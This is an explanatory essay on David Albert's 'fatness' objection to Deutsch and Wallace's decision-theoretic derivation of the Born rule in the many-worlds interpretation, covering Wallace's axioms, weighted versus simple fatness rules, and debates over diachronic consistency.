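# Albert's fatness objection to deriving the Born rule from rational choice

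## How is the Born rule supposed to follow from rational choice?

The fatness objection concerns probability in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement happens. Some defenders of the interpretation, chiefly the physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace, argue that a rational person who believed it would still have to act as if the standard quantum probabilities were correct. The philosopher David Albert replied by imagining an agent who cares more about the outcomes in which he is fatter, and asking what is irrational about him.

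### One measurement, two branches

An electron has a property, spin, which comes out either up or down when someone measures it along a chosen axis. Before the measurement the electron can be in a superposition, a state that combines the two:

α|up⟩ + β|down⟩

The complex numbers α and β are the *amplitudes*, and the squares of their absolute values add up to one. In textbook quantum mechanics, the measurement makes this state collapse at random into one of its two parts. Under the *Born rule*, the chance of up is |α|² and the chance of down is |β|². If α is √(2/3), for example, the chance of up is two-thirds.

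In 1957 Hugh Everett III proposed to do without the collapse. The equation that governs electrons would then govern measuring devices and people as well, with no exceptions. Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, sets out in a few lines what follows. A working device that meets an "up" electron ends up reading "up", and one that meets a "down" electron ends up reading "down". Because the equation is linear, a device that meets the superposition ends in a superposition too:

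α|up⟩|device reads up⟩ + β|down⟩|device reads down⟩

An observer who looks at the device enters the state in the same way. Everett took this result literally and held that after the measurement one observer sees "up", another sees "down", and neither notices the other.

They fail to notice each other because of decoherence, the process by which interaction with the surroundings suppresses interference between the parts of a superposition. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) explain in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that each part then evolves almost independently of the rest. Such an effectively independent, roughly classical course of events is a *branch*, and the squared absolute value of its amplitude is its *branch weight*. Decoherence defines branches only approximately. Greaves (2003) points out in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that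 a slightly different way of dividing up the state can greatly change the number of branches with a given outcome without changing their total weight. There is therefore no definite number of my successors who see up, although they have a definite total weight.

### Where probability goes missing

We ordinarily give probabilities to things that may or may not happen. Here both results happen, and the observer can know this in advance, so it is hard to see what it could mean for "up" to be two-thirds likely. Wallace calls this the incoherence problem. His quantitative problem is to explain why, if probability does make sense here, the probabilities should equal the branch weights rather than one half for each of the two outcomes.

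Everett gave a partial answer by showing that, in a long run of measurements, the branches whose recorded frequencies differ greatly from the Born rule's predictions have very little total weight. But as Mandolesi observes, this helps only if we already have a reason to neglect low-weight branches, and the natural reason would be that they are improbable.

Greaves asks what an Everettian would lose by giving up on probability. One loss is practical, since a person who expects to have many successors needs some way to weigh their interests when she makes a choice. She would also lose her evidence for the theory. Every possible sequence of results occurs on some branch, so without a ranking of branches the theory predicts little more than that anything can be observed. No laboratory record would then give anyone a reason to believe it.

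In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999), Deutsch argued that rationality alone requires anyone who accepts quantum theory without any postulate about probability to choose between bets on measurements as if the Born rule held. Barnum, Caves and colleagues replied within months, in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999), that the derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. Wallace spent much of the following decade rebuilding the argument with its assumptions stated explicitly. The version relevant to Albert's objection is in Wallace's *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, a 2009 preprint published in 2010 as the book chapter "How to Prove the Born Rule".

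### Expected utility without uncertainty

Suppose someone offers you an even bet of five dollars on heads. Decision theory recommends that you take it if

Pr(heads) × V(+$5) + Pr(tails) × V(−$5) > V($0)

where Pr is your probability and V your *utility*, a number for how good each payoff is to you. The left-hand side is the *expected utility* of the bet. It isn't obvious that a sensible person has to choose by this formula. She might look only at the worst that can happen, for instance.

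The usual defence is a *representation theorem*, the best-known of which was proved by the statistician Leonard Savage. It starts from preferences alone. Suppose that you can rank any two bets, that there are enough bets to rank, and that your ranking satisfies certain conditions, such as transitivity (if you prefer a to b and b to c, you prefer a to c) and dominance (if one bet leaves you better off than another whatever happens, you prefer it). The theorem shows that there is exactly one probability function, and essentially one utility function, for which you always prefer the bet with the higher expected utility. Someone whose choices fit no such pair of functions must be breaking at least one of the conditions.

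Wallace stresses that Savage's theorem doesn't determine which probabilities an agent should have. An agent who assigns a probability of 99/100 to heads, on a coin that looks perfectly fair, violates none of its conditions. Most decision theorists simply postulate, as an extra principle, that she should match her probabilities to the known objective chances. Deutsch and Wallace want the conditions of rationality, together with the physics, to determine the probabilities as well.

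Decision theory is a theory of choice under uncertainty, so it may not seem to apply to an Everettian who knows the quantum state and seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. Some Everettians, including Wallace at the time, replied that a person about to branch should feel uncertain anyway. Greaves rejects that reply because Alice knows before the measurement that she will see up and that she will see down, and there is no further fact for her to be ignorant of. But Greaves thinks decision theory still applies, because you have a reason to take account of several successors when you branch, as you do in an ordinary gamble. In the gamble, the reason is that you don't know which successor will be real, while in branching it is that they are all real and all of them are your future.

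The numbers that take the place of probabilities then measure how much the agent cares about each branch, and Greaves calls them a *caring measure*. In her example, if she signs a form before a spin measurement, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, nobody eats anything. Suppose she values chocolate at 1, nothing at 0 and olives at −1. Then she should sign if she cares more about the spin-down branch than the spin-up one, and likelihood plays no part in the decision.

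Put this way, the Born rule becomes a claim about concern, namely that a rational agent's caring measure equals branch weight. It also becomes easier to doubt. Greaves herself did not think that the proof then current could force it on anyone. That proof assumed that an agent is indifferent to how an experimenter carries out a measurement, and people who care about the number of their successors have no reason to grant this, because different procedures branch differently. (She rejected their position on other grounds, since the number isn't well defined.)

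### What Wallace assumes

Wallace's agent knows that the Everett interpretation is true and knows the relevant branch weights. He chooses between *acts*. An act includes preparing a system, measuring it and making the payments that follow, since these are all physical processes that a single transformation of the quantum state can represent together. A *reward* is whatever the agent cares about in a branch considered by itself, so two states with the same reward are equally good to him. In Wallace's example, a man who has just won a million dollars doesn't care what colour the cheque is.

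Some of the axioms concern which acts are available. The important one is *erasure*. If two branch states have the same reward, the agent can perform some act on the first and some act on the second that bring both to exactly the same physical state. Wallace has in mind someone who collects his winnings and then throws away the particle along with every record of how it was measured. Taken literally, this is a strong assumption, because the two final states have to be identical in every microscopic detail. Wallace argues that an agent lacks the fine control to know which erasing act he is performing, so if any of them is available, all should count as available.

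The other axioms concern preference, and three of them carry the argument.

*Branching indifference* requires an agent not to care about extra branching that leaves all rewards unchanged. Wallace argues that nobody could live by any other policy, because branching happens constantly, nobody can control it, and the number of branches is indefinite. Mandolesi points out that the formal version doesn't mention branching and requires indifference to *any* act that keeps the agent within the same reward. The proof needs this broader condition because it also applies the axiom to erasures.

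*State supervenience* requires that preferences between acts depend only on the physical states the acts produce, so two acts that produce the same final state must have the same value.

*Diachronic consistency* requires an agent's present preferences to agree with those his future selves will have about their own choices. Suppose an act will split him into several branches, and on each of them his later self will choose between two further acts. If every later self likes the first option at least as well as the second, the agent must now like the plan of taking the first options at least as well as the plan of taking the second. If one of the later selves also strictly prefers the first option, and the agent cares at all about that branch, he must strictly prefer the first plan now. It follows that if all the later selves are indifferent, he must be indifferent too.

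Mandolesi finds two ideas in this last axiom. One is that preferences should not change with time, which already follows from state supervenience where no branching occurs. The other is that agreement among the selves on the separate branches should settle the agent's preference about the whole. The second idea is what the axiom really adds, and he compares it to the independence axiom of classical decision theory, which says that a preference between two gambles depends only on the parts where they differ.

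### Equal weights

The centre of the proof is a result that Wallace calls the equivalence lemma, *Equivalence* for short: if two acts give every reward the same total branch weight, the agent must value them equally. The simplest case is a pair of opposite bets. Both acts measure the same electron. Act A pays a prize on up, and act B pays the same prize on down. The resulting states are

A: α|up⟩|prize⟩ + β|down⟩|no prize⟩

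B: α|up⟩|no prize⟩ + β|down⟩|prize⟩

Suppose that α and β are equal. The argument then runs as follows.

1. *Erase the record.* After either act, the self who won can destroy every trace of which result he won on, and the self who lost can do the same. By the erasure axiom they can do it in such a way that a winner ends in the same blank state whether he won through A or through B, and likewise for a loser. This gives

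   A, then erasure: α|blank⟩|prize⟩ + β|blank′⟩|no prize⟩

   B, then erasure: β|blank⟩|prize⟩ + α|blank′⟩|no prize⟩

2. *The later selves do not mind.* Each of them keeps the reward he had. By branching indifference, each is indifferent between erasing the record and leaving it alone.

3. *Pass the indifference back.* All the later selves are indifferent, so by diachronic consistency the agent is indifferent beforehand between A and A-then-erasure. In the same way he is indifferent between B and B-then-erasure.

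4. *Compare the final states.* With α equal to β, the two states after erasure are one and the same. By state supervenience the agent is indifferent between A-then-erasure and B-then-erasure.

5. *Join the links.* Indifference is transitive, by the axiom that preferences form an ordering, so the agent is indifferent between A and B.

An agent who wants the prize and is indifferent between getting it on up and getting it on down must care about the two branches equally. His caring measure is therefore one half for each branch, and the argument reaches this result without using the concept of chance.

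The proof is about ordinary bets, but it relies on destroying evidence that nobody ordinarily destroys. Wallace (2005) illustrates this step in an unpublished essay, *Three kinds of branching universe*, with a thousand-dollar bet on whether a particle decays. Payment itself erases all trace of the decay and of the bet. A millisecond later, betting for and betting against decay have led to exactly the same world, and the agent could not have spent the money any sooner. If a banknote is worth the same to its owner whether the record is erased or intact, the two bets are equally good without the erasure too.

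The argument uses the equality of the amplitudes only at step 4. Only their absolute values need to be equal, since erasure can also remove a difference of phase. If α is larger than β, the prize is on the heavier branch after A and on the lighter one after B, and no erasure can make those two states the same.

### Unequal weights

Wallace handles unequal weights by adding branches until he can apply the equal-weight case. Suppose act C measures an electron with weights of 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, and gives a prize for up. Act D measures a system with three possible results, each of weight 1/3, and gives the same prize for two of them. Both acts give the prize a total weight of 2/3.

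After C, the winner can make a further measurement, unrelated to his prize, that splits his branch into two equal halves. A separate axiom guarantees that such measurements are available. The winner is indifferent to making it, by branching indifference, so by diachronic consistency the agent is indifferent beforehand between C and C with the extra split. C with the extra split produces three branches of weight 1/3, two of them with the prize, as D does. As before, erasure and state supervenience then imply that the agent must value C and D equally. The three branches of D matter equally to him, again by swapping prizes between them, so the two winning branches together have two-thirds of his concern. The single winning branch of C must therefore have two-thirds as well.

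Someone who gave every branch equal importance would object to the first step. He would give the prize in C a weight of one half, because it falls on one of two branches, but after the extra split he would give it two thirds, because it falls on two of three. To keep his rule, he must deny either that the winner is indifferent to the extra measurement or that the winner's indifference should make the person who placed the bet indifferent too.

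The general proof uses the same device on both acts. Suppose the first act pays on branches of weight 1/2 and 1/6, and the second on two branches of weight 1/3. The proof splits each paying branch of the first act in the proportions of the second, into halves, and each paying branch of the second in the proportions of the first, three to one. Both acts now pay on branches of weight 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12, and after erasure they coincide. The method works for any proportions, so it also covers irrational weights.

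Given Equivalence, the rest of the argument is close to textbook decision theory. Wallace shows that an agent can disregard a branch entirely only if its weight is zero, and that between two acts with the same two possible rewards, he must prefer the one that puts more weight on the better reward. On the utility scale, the best reward has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any intermediate reward is the weight u at which the agent is indifferent between having that reward for certain and having the best reward on weight u and the worst on the remainder. Diachronic consistency lets him replace each intermediate reward, branch by branch, with the matching gamble, until every act is a gamble between the best and worst rewards. He can then compare acts by multiplying each reward's utility by its branch weight and adding the results, which is the expected utility formula with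 branch weights as the probabilities.

Mandolesi checked the formal proof line by line and judged it "for the most part, correct". He listed repairs that he thought could plausibly be made, so the serious dispute is over the axioms. Blackshaw and Franklin list published attacks on branching indifference and state supervenience. Wallace argues that Albert's agent violates diachronic consistency, which the proof uses at step 3 to infer that the person who has yet to choose is indifferent because their later selves will be.

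## What is the fatness rule, and what is it meant to show?

Albert presented the fatness argument in Oxford on 20 July 2007, at one of two conferences held that year for the fiftieth anniversary of Everett's paper. *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007) records the philosopher David Papineau's comment on the talk and the questions from the floor. That September, Albert returned to the subject at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, in a talk called *Probability in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2007). The written version is his chapter *Probability in the Everett picture* (2010) in *Many Worlds?*, the volume that came out of the two conferences and also contains Wallace's proof. He reprinted the chapter almost unchanged at the end of his book *After Physics* (2015).

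Bacciagaluppi (2013) explains in *Worlds Galore?*, a review of the conference volume, that the chapter contains two main objections. The first is that the Everett interpretation could not explain why we have observed the frequencies we have, even if we could use it to decide how to bet. The second is about betting itself, and it includes the fatness argument.

Albert agreed with Greaves in Oxford that a person about to branch should expect every result, and that the numbers in their calculations therefore measure how much they care about each branch. Greaves had concluded that one particular principle of rationality gives an Everettian everything she needs from probability, but Albert doubts that it is a principle of rationality.

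### The argument

Albert imagines an agent who cares more about what happens on branches where he is fatter. If asked why, the agent can answer that there is more of him on those branches. The argument based on this example has three premises.

1. The derivation of the Born rule depends on Equivalence, the claim that only the total branch weight of each reward matters.
2. An agent can care about branches in proportion to some physical difference between them, such as his own body mass, even though he is indifferent to that difference in itself. An agent who does this violates Equivalence.
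3. He is no less rational than an agent who follows the Born rule.

It follows that rationality does not require Equivalence, and that no one way of caring about branches is uniquely rational. In a review of *After Physics*, the philosopher David Baker (2015) similarly takes Albert's point to be that weighting branches by the observer's mass violates Equivalence without being irrational, so Equivalence cannot be a principle of rationality.

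None of this disputes the mathematics. If Albert's agent is rational, at least one of Wallace's axioms demands more than rationality does.

Wallace, who first heard the rule from Albert in conversation, reports that Albert meant it purely as a counterexample, not as advice on how to live, and that the remark about there being "more of him" was tongue-in-cheek. One counterexample is enough, because Deutsch and Wallace claim that *every* alternative to the Born rule is irrational. The rule is silly, but people can have silly concerns without being irrational. The choice of body mass is arbitrary, and height or any other physical quantity that is always positive and can differ from branch to branch would do as well.

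### Two versions of the rule

Two different rules fit the description so far. Under the *simple fatness rule*, the agent cares about each branch in proportion to his body mass there and ignores branch weight altogether. If his mass on branch *i* is mᵢ, that branch gets the share

cᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Under the *weighted fatness rule*, he cares about each branch in proportion to its branch weight wᵢ multiplied by his body mass there:

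cᵢ = wᵢmᵢ / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ)

Wallace describes the rule in this second form, with mass in kilograms and the total scaled to one.

The simple rule is a poor counterexample, because a defender of the Born rule can reject it without discussing fatness. If the agent has the same body mass on every branch, the simple rule tells him to care about every branch equally. When there are two such branches and one has a reward, the reward gets 1/2 of his concern. If the winner then makes a measurement with two results, two of the three branches have the reward, and it gets 2/3. Since the number of branches is indefinite, the simple rule does not determine how much he should care about the reward. It also leads him to care as much about a branch of weight one in a million as about one with nearly all the weight, provided that he is equally fat on both.

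The weighted rule has neither defect. When a branch of weight w divides into branches of weights w′ and w″, the new weights add up to w. If the agent's mass m stays the same, then w′m + w″m = wm, so the new branches together get the same share of his concern as the original branch did, however many times it divides.

Suppose that an electron's up and down branches each have a weight of 0.5, and that the agent's mass is 90 kg on the up branch and 60 kg on the down branch. Multiplying each branch's weight by the agent's mass there gives 0.5 × 90 = 45 for up and 0.5 × 60 = 30 for down, which add up to 75. Up's share is therefore 45/75, or 0.6, and down's is 0.4. The table compares four rules on this example. The last column gives the share for up after a further measurement has split the up branch into two branches of equal weight.

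| Rule | Share for up | Share for up after the extra split |
|---|---|---|
| Born rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal importance for every branch | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Simple fatness rule | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Weighted fatness rule | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the agent is offered a choice between a prize on up and the same prize on down, each act gives the prize a total branch weight of one half, so by Equivalence he should be indifferent. Under the weighted rule he prefers the prize on up, where he is fatter, and he will accept a smaller prize to have it there. If his utility is proportional to money, he prefers $70 on up to $100 on down, since 0.6 × 70 is 42 and 0.4 × 100 is 40. Someone who follows the Born rule would value the two at 35 and 50 and choose the $100 on down.

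He still takes branch weight into account. If up had a weight of 0.4 and down a weight of 0.6, both products would be 36, and he would be indifferent between the two prizes. When his body mass is the same on every branch, he chooses exactly as someone following the Born rule would.

The weighted rule also avoids a problem that Wallace finds in a different alternative, in which an agent follows the Born rule but calculates the weights from a quantum state other than the real one. Two acts may produce the same real state but different imaginary ones, so this agent can give different values to the same physical situation, which violates state supervenience. Albert's agent needs only the real state, because it includes both the branch weights and the mass of his body on each branch.

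Wallace classes the fatness rule as a "wrong-probability" rule, under which an agent maximises expected utility but uses numbers other than the branch weights. If the agent's body mass on each branch depends only on the measurement result, and not on his bets, he bets like a person in a single world who thinks that up has a probability of 0.6. Savage's conditions allow any such probability, so Wallace needs a further requirement to exclude Albert's agent.

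### Why is fatness not just part of the reward?

After the talk, an audience member asked whether fatness was a physical property, and Albert said it was. The questioner then asked, "So why isn't that just part of the payoff?" and added that they would rather be thin.

If the questioner were right, there would be no counterexample. If the agent likes being fat, and likes a prize more when he is fat, then being fat with the prize is a different reward from being thin with the prize. A prize on up gives a weight of one half to the first reward, and a prize on down gives a weight of one half to the second. The two acts no longer give every reward the same weight, so Equivalence does not require him to be indifferent between them, and he would be following the Born rule with an unusual taste.

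Albert answered with a test that involves no branching. The agent has two buttons: if he presses A he will certainly be fat, and if he presses B he will certainly be thin. Albert stipulated that the agent is indifferent between them, and so has no preference for being fat. His body mass must therefore be affecting his other choices in another way, as part of what Albert called, after Greaves, the caring measure (*Transcript discussion Albert*). The stipulation has what Albert called a "definite measurable cash value", because anyone could offer the agent the buttons and see what he does.

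The weighted rule passes this test because it scales the total to one. Suppose that everything apart from his body is the same whichever button he presses, and has utility u. Pressing A leads to a future in which he weighs 90 kg throughout. Its value is

(1 × 90 × u) / (1 × 90) = u

Pressing B gives (1 × 60 × u) / (1 × 60), which is also u. His mass cancels whenever it is the same on every branch, so it can affect his choices only when he is fatter on some branches than on others.

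Without the scaling, the two buttons would be worth 90u and 60u. The agent would want to be fat whenever u was positive, and to be thin whenever it was negative. The value of an act would then be

w₁(m₁u₁) + w₂(m₂u₂) + … + wₙ(mₙuₙ)

The unscaled rule is the ordinary Born-rule formula with the old utility multiplied by mass. Wallace's theorem allows an agent to have any utilities, so the rule does not contradict it.

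No choice of utilities for the contents of the separate branches turns the scaled rule into the Born rule, even if the utilities may depend on the agent's mass as well as on the prize. If he followed the Born rule, then since he doesn't care which button he presses, having the prize would need to have the same utility whether he is fat or thin, and so would not having it. We can set these utilities to 1 and 0. With equal branch weights, the Born rule then values a prize on up and a prize on down at one half each, but he prefers the prize on up.

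Bacciagaluppi finds the same distinction in Albert's chapter and explains it with a dollar. How good it is to win a dollar is one question, and how much it matters that you win it on this or that kind of branch is another. Albert's agent gives ordinary answers to the first question and strange ones to the second. (He is indifferent to being fat everywhere, but not to *which* of his later selves are fat, and Wallace's charge of inconsistency starts from there.)

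In his comment on the talk, Papineau had drawn a related distinction between two kinds of caring. One goes with wanting, and there each person may follow their own taste. The other goes with expecting, and is supposed to respond in some way to features of the world. Papineau kept this distinction even for an Everettian who has nothing to be uncertain about. He took Albert to be asking whether someone with no desire to be fat could rationally care more, in the second sense, about the fat future than the thin one when the branch weights are equal. He said he didn't know, but suspected that Albert was right and that the proof does not force the Born rule on Everettians.

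His distinction makes the third premise harder to defend than it first appears. If the caring measure were a matter of taste, the agent could choose any measure he liked. If it has to respond to the world, he can point out that his body mass is as real as the branch weight. Someone may reply that body mass is the wrong feature to respond to, and a remark by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold in the conference discussions could support that reply. According to Bacciagaluppi, Myrvold held that branch weights are, in a specific sense, the only natural weights definable from the mathematical structure of quantum states alone. Defining body mass requires further physics. But Myrvold thought that this doesn't show that it is rational to adopt branch weights, even in a many-worlds setting. Betting by a less natural quantity is not in itself a mistake in reasoning.

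### The same example against Zurek

Albert also uses the fatness rule against the physicist Wojciech Zurek's derivation of the Born rule, which relies on symmetry rather than axioms of preference. Zurek considers an electron whose up and down states have equal amplitudes and are each correlated with a different state of the surroundings. Swapping up and down in the electron changes the combined state, and a matching swap in the surroundings restores it. Zurek assumes that a change in the surroundings alone cannot affect the electron's probabilities. Since the second swap restores the original state without changing these probabilities, the first swap cannot have changed them either. But the first swap exchanged the probabilities of up and down, so the two must be equal.

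Suppose the agent's body is part of the surroundings, and he weighs 90 kg on the up branch and 60 kg on the down branch. Under the fatness rule, the up result initially gets 0.6 of his concern. After the exchange in the electron, the up result occurs with the 60 kg body and gets 0.4. The exchange in the surroundings then puts the up result back with the 90 kg body, and its share returns to 0.6. A change outside the electron has therefore altered how much he cares about the up result, whereas Zurek assumes that such a change cannot alter a result's probability. To use Zurek's argument against this agent, an Everettian would have to show that it is irrational for the agent's concern about a result to depend on anything beyond the electron, including his own body.

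## Does the fatness rule set an agent against his future selves?

Albert's two-button test offers the agent a choice between being fat on every branch and being thin on every branch. Wallace's reply concerns an agent who can be fat on some branches and thin on others. This agent doesn't mind dieting in itself, but before a bet he wants his winning selves to gain weight and his losing selves to diet, because this shifts his concern towards the branches with the prize. Once he has won or lost, he no longer has that reason. Wallace concludes that the weighted fatness rule violates diachronic consistency, because the agent's preferences before the bet don't match those of his later selves.

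### The conflict in numbers

Suppose that the agent bets on an electron whose up and down branches have equal weight. Winning is worth 1 to him and losing is worth 0, and unless he does something about it he will weigh 75 kg on both branches. The bet is then worth 0.5. If the winner goes up to 100 kg and the loser goes down to 50 kg, it is worth

(0.5 × 100 × 1 + 0.5 × 50 × 0) / (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50) = 50/75 ≈ 0.67

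Both later selves are indifferent to the plan. The winner has the same prize at either weight, and once he considers only his own branch, his body mass cancels out of the calculation. But the agent strictly prefers the plan beforehand, which is enough to violate the axiom.

A small cost turns the later selves' indifference into opposition. Suppose that changing weight is unpleasant and takes 0.05 from each of them.

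| Plan | Value to the winner | Value to the loser | Value before the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 75 kg | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 kg and 50 kg, at no cost | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 100 kg and 50 kg, at a cost of 0.05 each | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.62 |

Every later self now objects to the plan, but the agent still prefers it beforehand, by 0.62 to 0.50. He would keep preferring it until each self's loss reached about 0.17.

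Wallace points out that such an agent has a motive to hire "minders" to force the diets on his later selves. On these figures, he would still hire them if they cost each self a further 0.1, since that leaves 0.52. The later selves would then be willing to pay the minders 0.04 to leave. If the minders accepted, the agent would have paid on both branches to hire them and again to dismiss them, and gained nothing on either. An agent who foresaw this would look for minders who refuse bribes.

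### Where the proof breaks down

The agent respects state supervenience and branching indifference, the other two axioms on which the proof of Equivalence mainly relies. He respects state supervenience because his valuation uses only the branch weights, body masses and rewards in the final state, so he values two acts equally whenever they produce the same state. He also respects branching indifference. If every branch has the same reward, with utility u, the act is worth u however many branches there are and whatever he weighs on them, so he is indifferent to any act that keeps his reward the same on every branch.

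In the earlier example, he weighs 90 kg on the up branch and 60 kg on the down branch. Act A, with the prize on up, is worth 0.6 to him, and act B, with the prize on down, is worth 0.4. In the next step of the proof, the later selves erase the record of the measurement, so that someone who won through A ends in exactly the same physical state, and so with the same body mass, as someone who won through B. If the erasure leaves everyone at 75 kg, each act followed by erasure is worth 0.5.

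The agent agrees that the two final states are identical and equally good, and that none of his later selves minds the erasure. He rejects step 3, which requires the person placing the bet to share their indifference. Before the bet, he prefers A without the erasure and B with it, because for him erasing the record includes a change of diet.

In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, Mallah (2008) makes a general version of this objection to an earlier form of Wallace's argument, and mentions Albert's rule as an example. An agent may not care about some physical detail in itself and still care about erasing it, if the detail helps determine how much each branch counts.

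### Is consistency part of being an agent?

Wallace holds that an agent cannot act at all without diachronic consistency. Carrying out a decision takes time, and getting what one wanted from it takes more. Someone whose preferences did not stay consistent for that long could not deliberate and then act on the result.

He admits that people sometimes plan against themselves, as when he asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine. But people don't generally consider such situations rational, and they see them as conflicts in which the present self keeps a later one from what he will want. The arrangement also depends on a good deal of consistency elsewhere, since he trusts that the friend will still be willing to refuse him later in the evening and that he will be glad of it in the morning.

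Wallace even allows that it would be callous but not irrational for someone to make a copy of himself, send it to do a dangerous job and take steps to stop it shirking. He objects to conflict on the scale of Everettian branching, which happens at least trillions of times per second. He argues that if every branching could set a person against his successors, there could be no agents in an Everettian world.

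Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, answers that nobody has to make decisions trillions of times per second. Even if constant conflict would make agency impossible, this would not justify an axiom that forbids any violation at all, and the proof needs the axiom in that strict form.

Most branching makes no immediate difference to anyone's weight, and small differences create only small conflicts. If the winner in the example weighs one gram more than the loser, the agent's share of concern for him is about 0.500003, so arranging the extra gram is worth only about three millionths of the prize. A serious conflict requires a large difference in body mass between branches that also differ in how well things go. Such differences build up over months, and most long-term plans can turn out well or badly, so an agent who followed the rule would often have some reason to interfere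 with his later selves' meals. This would be a strange way to live, but he could still make plans and carry out many of them.

Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, doubts that real people satisfy the axiom of diachronic consistency. Our values change over time, partly because of our own earlier decisions, and we cannot reliably predict how. At most, we can say that the axiom often holds approximately in the short term, which is too weak an assumption to prove a theorem like Wallace's. Kent argues that if violations are a matter of degree, Wallace needs to compare how badly different strategies violate the axiom and in what circumstances.

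Kent does describe one strategy for which the axiom has some appeal. An agent judges an act by how he fares at the fifth percentile of branch weight, and so ignores the worst 5 per cent. Someone offers to pay him to stand in a radiation field where the risk of death is, say, 0.1 per cent per second. He accepts for one second, because the fatal branches fall within the part he ignores, and he would accept again at each later second. If he decides about a whole hour at once, he refuses, because the fatal branches have about 97 per cent of the weight. His answer therefore depends on whether he decides second by second or all at once. Kent still considers the strategy defensible for decisions that are well separated.

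### Does the Born rule win by being available?

Wallace considers a sceptic who suggests that rational action may be impossible in an Everettian world. Arguing that rational action requires diachronic consistency would then be no use. He answers that an agent who follows the Born rule satisfies every axiom, so at least one rational strategy exists, and the axioms only rule out the others.

This answer assumes that a strategy is rational if it satisfies the axioms. In the second part of his analysis (2018), Mandolesi objects that Wallace calls his conditions "rationality axioms" and then dismisses counterexamples as irrational because they violate them, although a good counterexample could equally be a reason to give up an axiom. Mandolesi prefers to call the conditions preference axioms until someone has shown that they are reasonable. He is criticizing Wallace's book *The Emergent Multiverse*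 (2012), in which Wallace keeps diachronic consistency, again describes it as ruling out conflicts of interest between an agent and his future selves, and again answers rival rules by appeal to the axioms.

Kent uses a thought experiment to argue that a strategy can be available without there being any reason to adopt it. The inhabitants of a simulated multiverse know that pressing a button creates new universes, but not how many. They would like to give each universe equal importance but cannot. Their simulators write a number into every universe, and the numbers for any given outcome always add up to the same total. Weighting universes by these numbers is the only available rule that makes an outcome's importance independent of how many universes contain it. Yet the numbers are only bookkeeping, and Kent sees no reason why anyone should care about them. An Everettian can reply that branch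 weight is part of the physics, not a label added by a simulator, but that reply depends on what branch weight is and not just on the claim that agents are able to follow the Born rule.

### Agreement across time or across branches?

Mandolesi also complains that Wallace defends diachronic consistency only as a rule about time, and state supervenience already implies that rule. The axiom adds that agreement among the selves on separate branches should settle the agent's preference about the whole, which Mandolesi calls Branch Independence.

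Albert's agent respects state supervenience, so he must violate Branch Independence. Unlike the drinker, who changes his mind about the same glass of wine, the agent never changes how he values the complete outcome, winner and loser together. The winner would agree to put on weight if he still judged that complete outcome, but he refuses because he now judges only his own branch.

The agent could try to remove the conflict by having each later self still take into account the branches that have split from his own. But then a winner with a losing counterpart elsewhere might choose differently from a winner without one, even if their own branches were physically identical. Wallace applies state supervenience to the state of the agent's own branch, so this policy would violate it.

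Mandolesi uses three bets to show that Branch Independence is not obvious. Bet A pays $1,000 on up and costs $100 on down, with equal branch weights, and the agent prefers it to doing nothing. Bet B pays $1,000 on up and nothing on down. Plan C is to play B and then, if it pays nothing, to play A. An agent who got nothing from B would want to play A, so diachronic consistency requires him to prefer C to B from the start. But B already leads to some branches with $1,000, and an agent with no way of measuring sets of branches might think that C only adds more of these, along with branches on which he loses $100. To prefer C, he has to believe that the $1,000 branches matter more in total after C than after B, and Mandolesi sees no reason why an Everettian must believe in such a measure.

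Albert's agent does have a measure, so this does not directly defend him. If his body mass is the same throughout and utility is proportional to money, he values C at $725 and B at $500, as someone following the Born rule would. But he denies that his measure must be unaffected by what his later selves do.

Finkelstein and Kent both describe people who care about a pattern across branches that no later self cares about. Finkelstein's Egalitarian prefers equal weights of $2 and $3 to equal weights of $1 and $4, because he wants his successors to fare as equally as possible. If each of his two successors branches in turn, he also wants equality between the two sets of descendants, but neither successor cares about the other's descendants. Kent can think it good for the future to contain one copy of himself as a king and another as a beggar, while knowing that the beggar would try to become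 a king. Kent argues that if it can be rational to send a copy to do a disagreeable job, it can be rational to want such variety and accept the conflict it brings.

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden raises a more general challenge from outside the debate about quantum mechanics. He argues that in judging rationality we should treat the relation between two moments of one person's life much like the relation between moments in different people's lives. On that view, a disagreement between the bettor and the winner is no more irrational in itself than one between a parent and a child. Wallace would see this as a serious drawback, since he thinks that accepting such a conflict means no longer seeing the earlier and later selves as the same person.

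Finkelstein also argues that the Born rule itself gives an agent a concern his successors lack, because he cares about the weights of the branches ahead and they do not ("do you even know the quantum weight of the branch you inhabit?"). The parallel is imperfect, because a successor can change his body mass but not the total weight of his branch. Ignoring that weight therefore never leads him to act against his predecessor's wishes.

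### Mallah's conserved quantity

Mallah later revised his paper to answer Wallace's reply to the fatness rule, and he denies any conflict. He thinks the amount of consciousness on each branch is what should count. If body mass matters, the most likely reason is that a fatter person has more consciousness. It would then be sensible to gain weight where life is good and lose it where life is bad, within the limits of health. The later selves would want this as much as the earlier one, so nobody would need minders.

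This removes the conflict, but only by changing what the agent wants. Mallah's agent wants a greater total of good experience, so he multiplies utility by body mass without scaling the weights to sum to one. In the diet example, the winner compares 100 × 0.95 with 75 × 1 and decides to gain weight. The loser compares 50 × (−0.05) with zero and stays as he is. The earlier self wants each of them to make that choice. But this is the unscaled rule again, which fails Albert's two-button test and doesn't contradict Wallace's theorem.

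Mallah's own counterexample concerns Bob, who can either inherit $1 million or split into two identical copies who inherit $500,000 each. Each copy would rather have the million, but Bob might reasonably choose to split because he values having more conscious life. Mallah presents this as a problem for diachronic consistency. But if the copies are on separate branches, Bob's preference more plainly conflicts with branching indifference, since he treats $500,000 on two branches as better than $500,000 on one.

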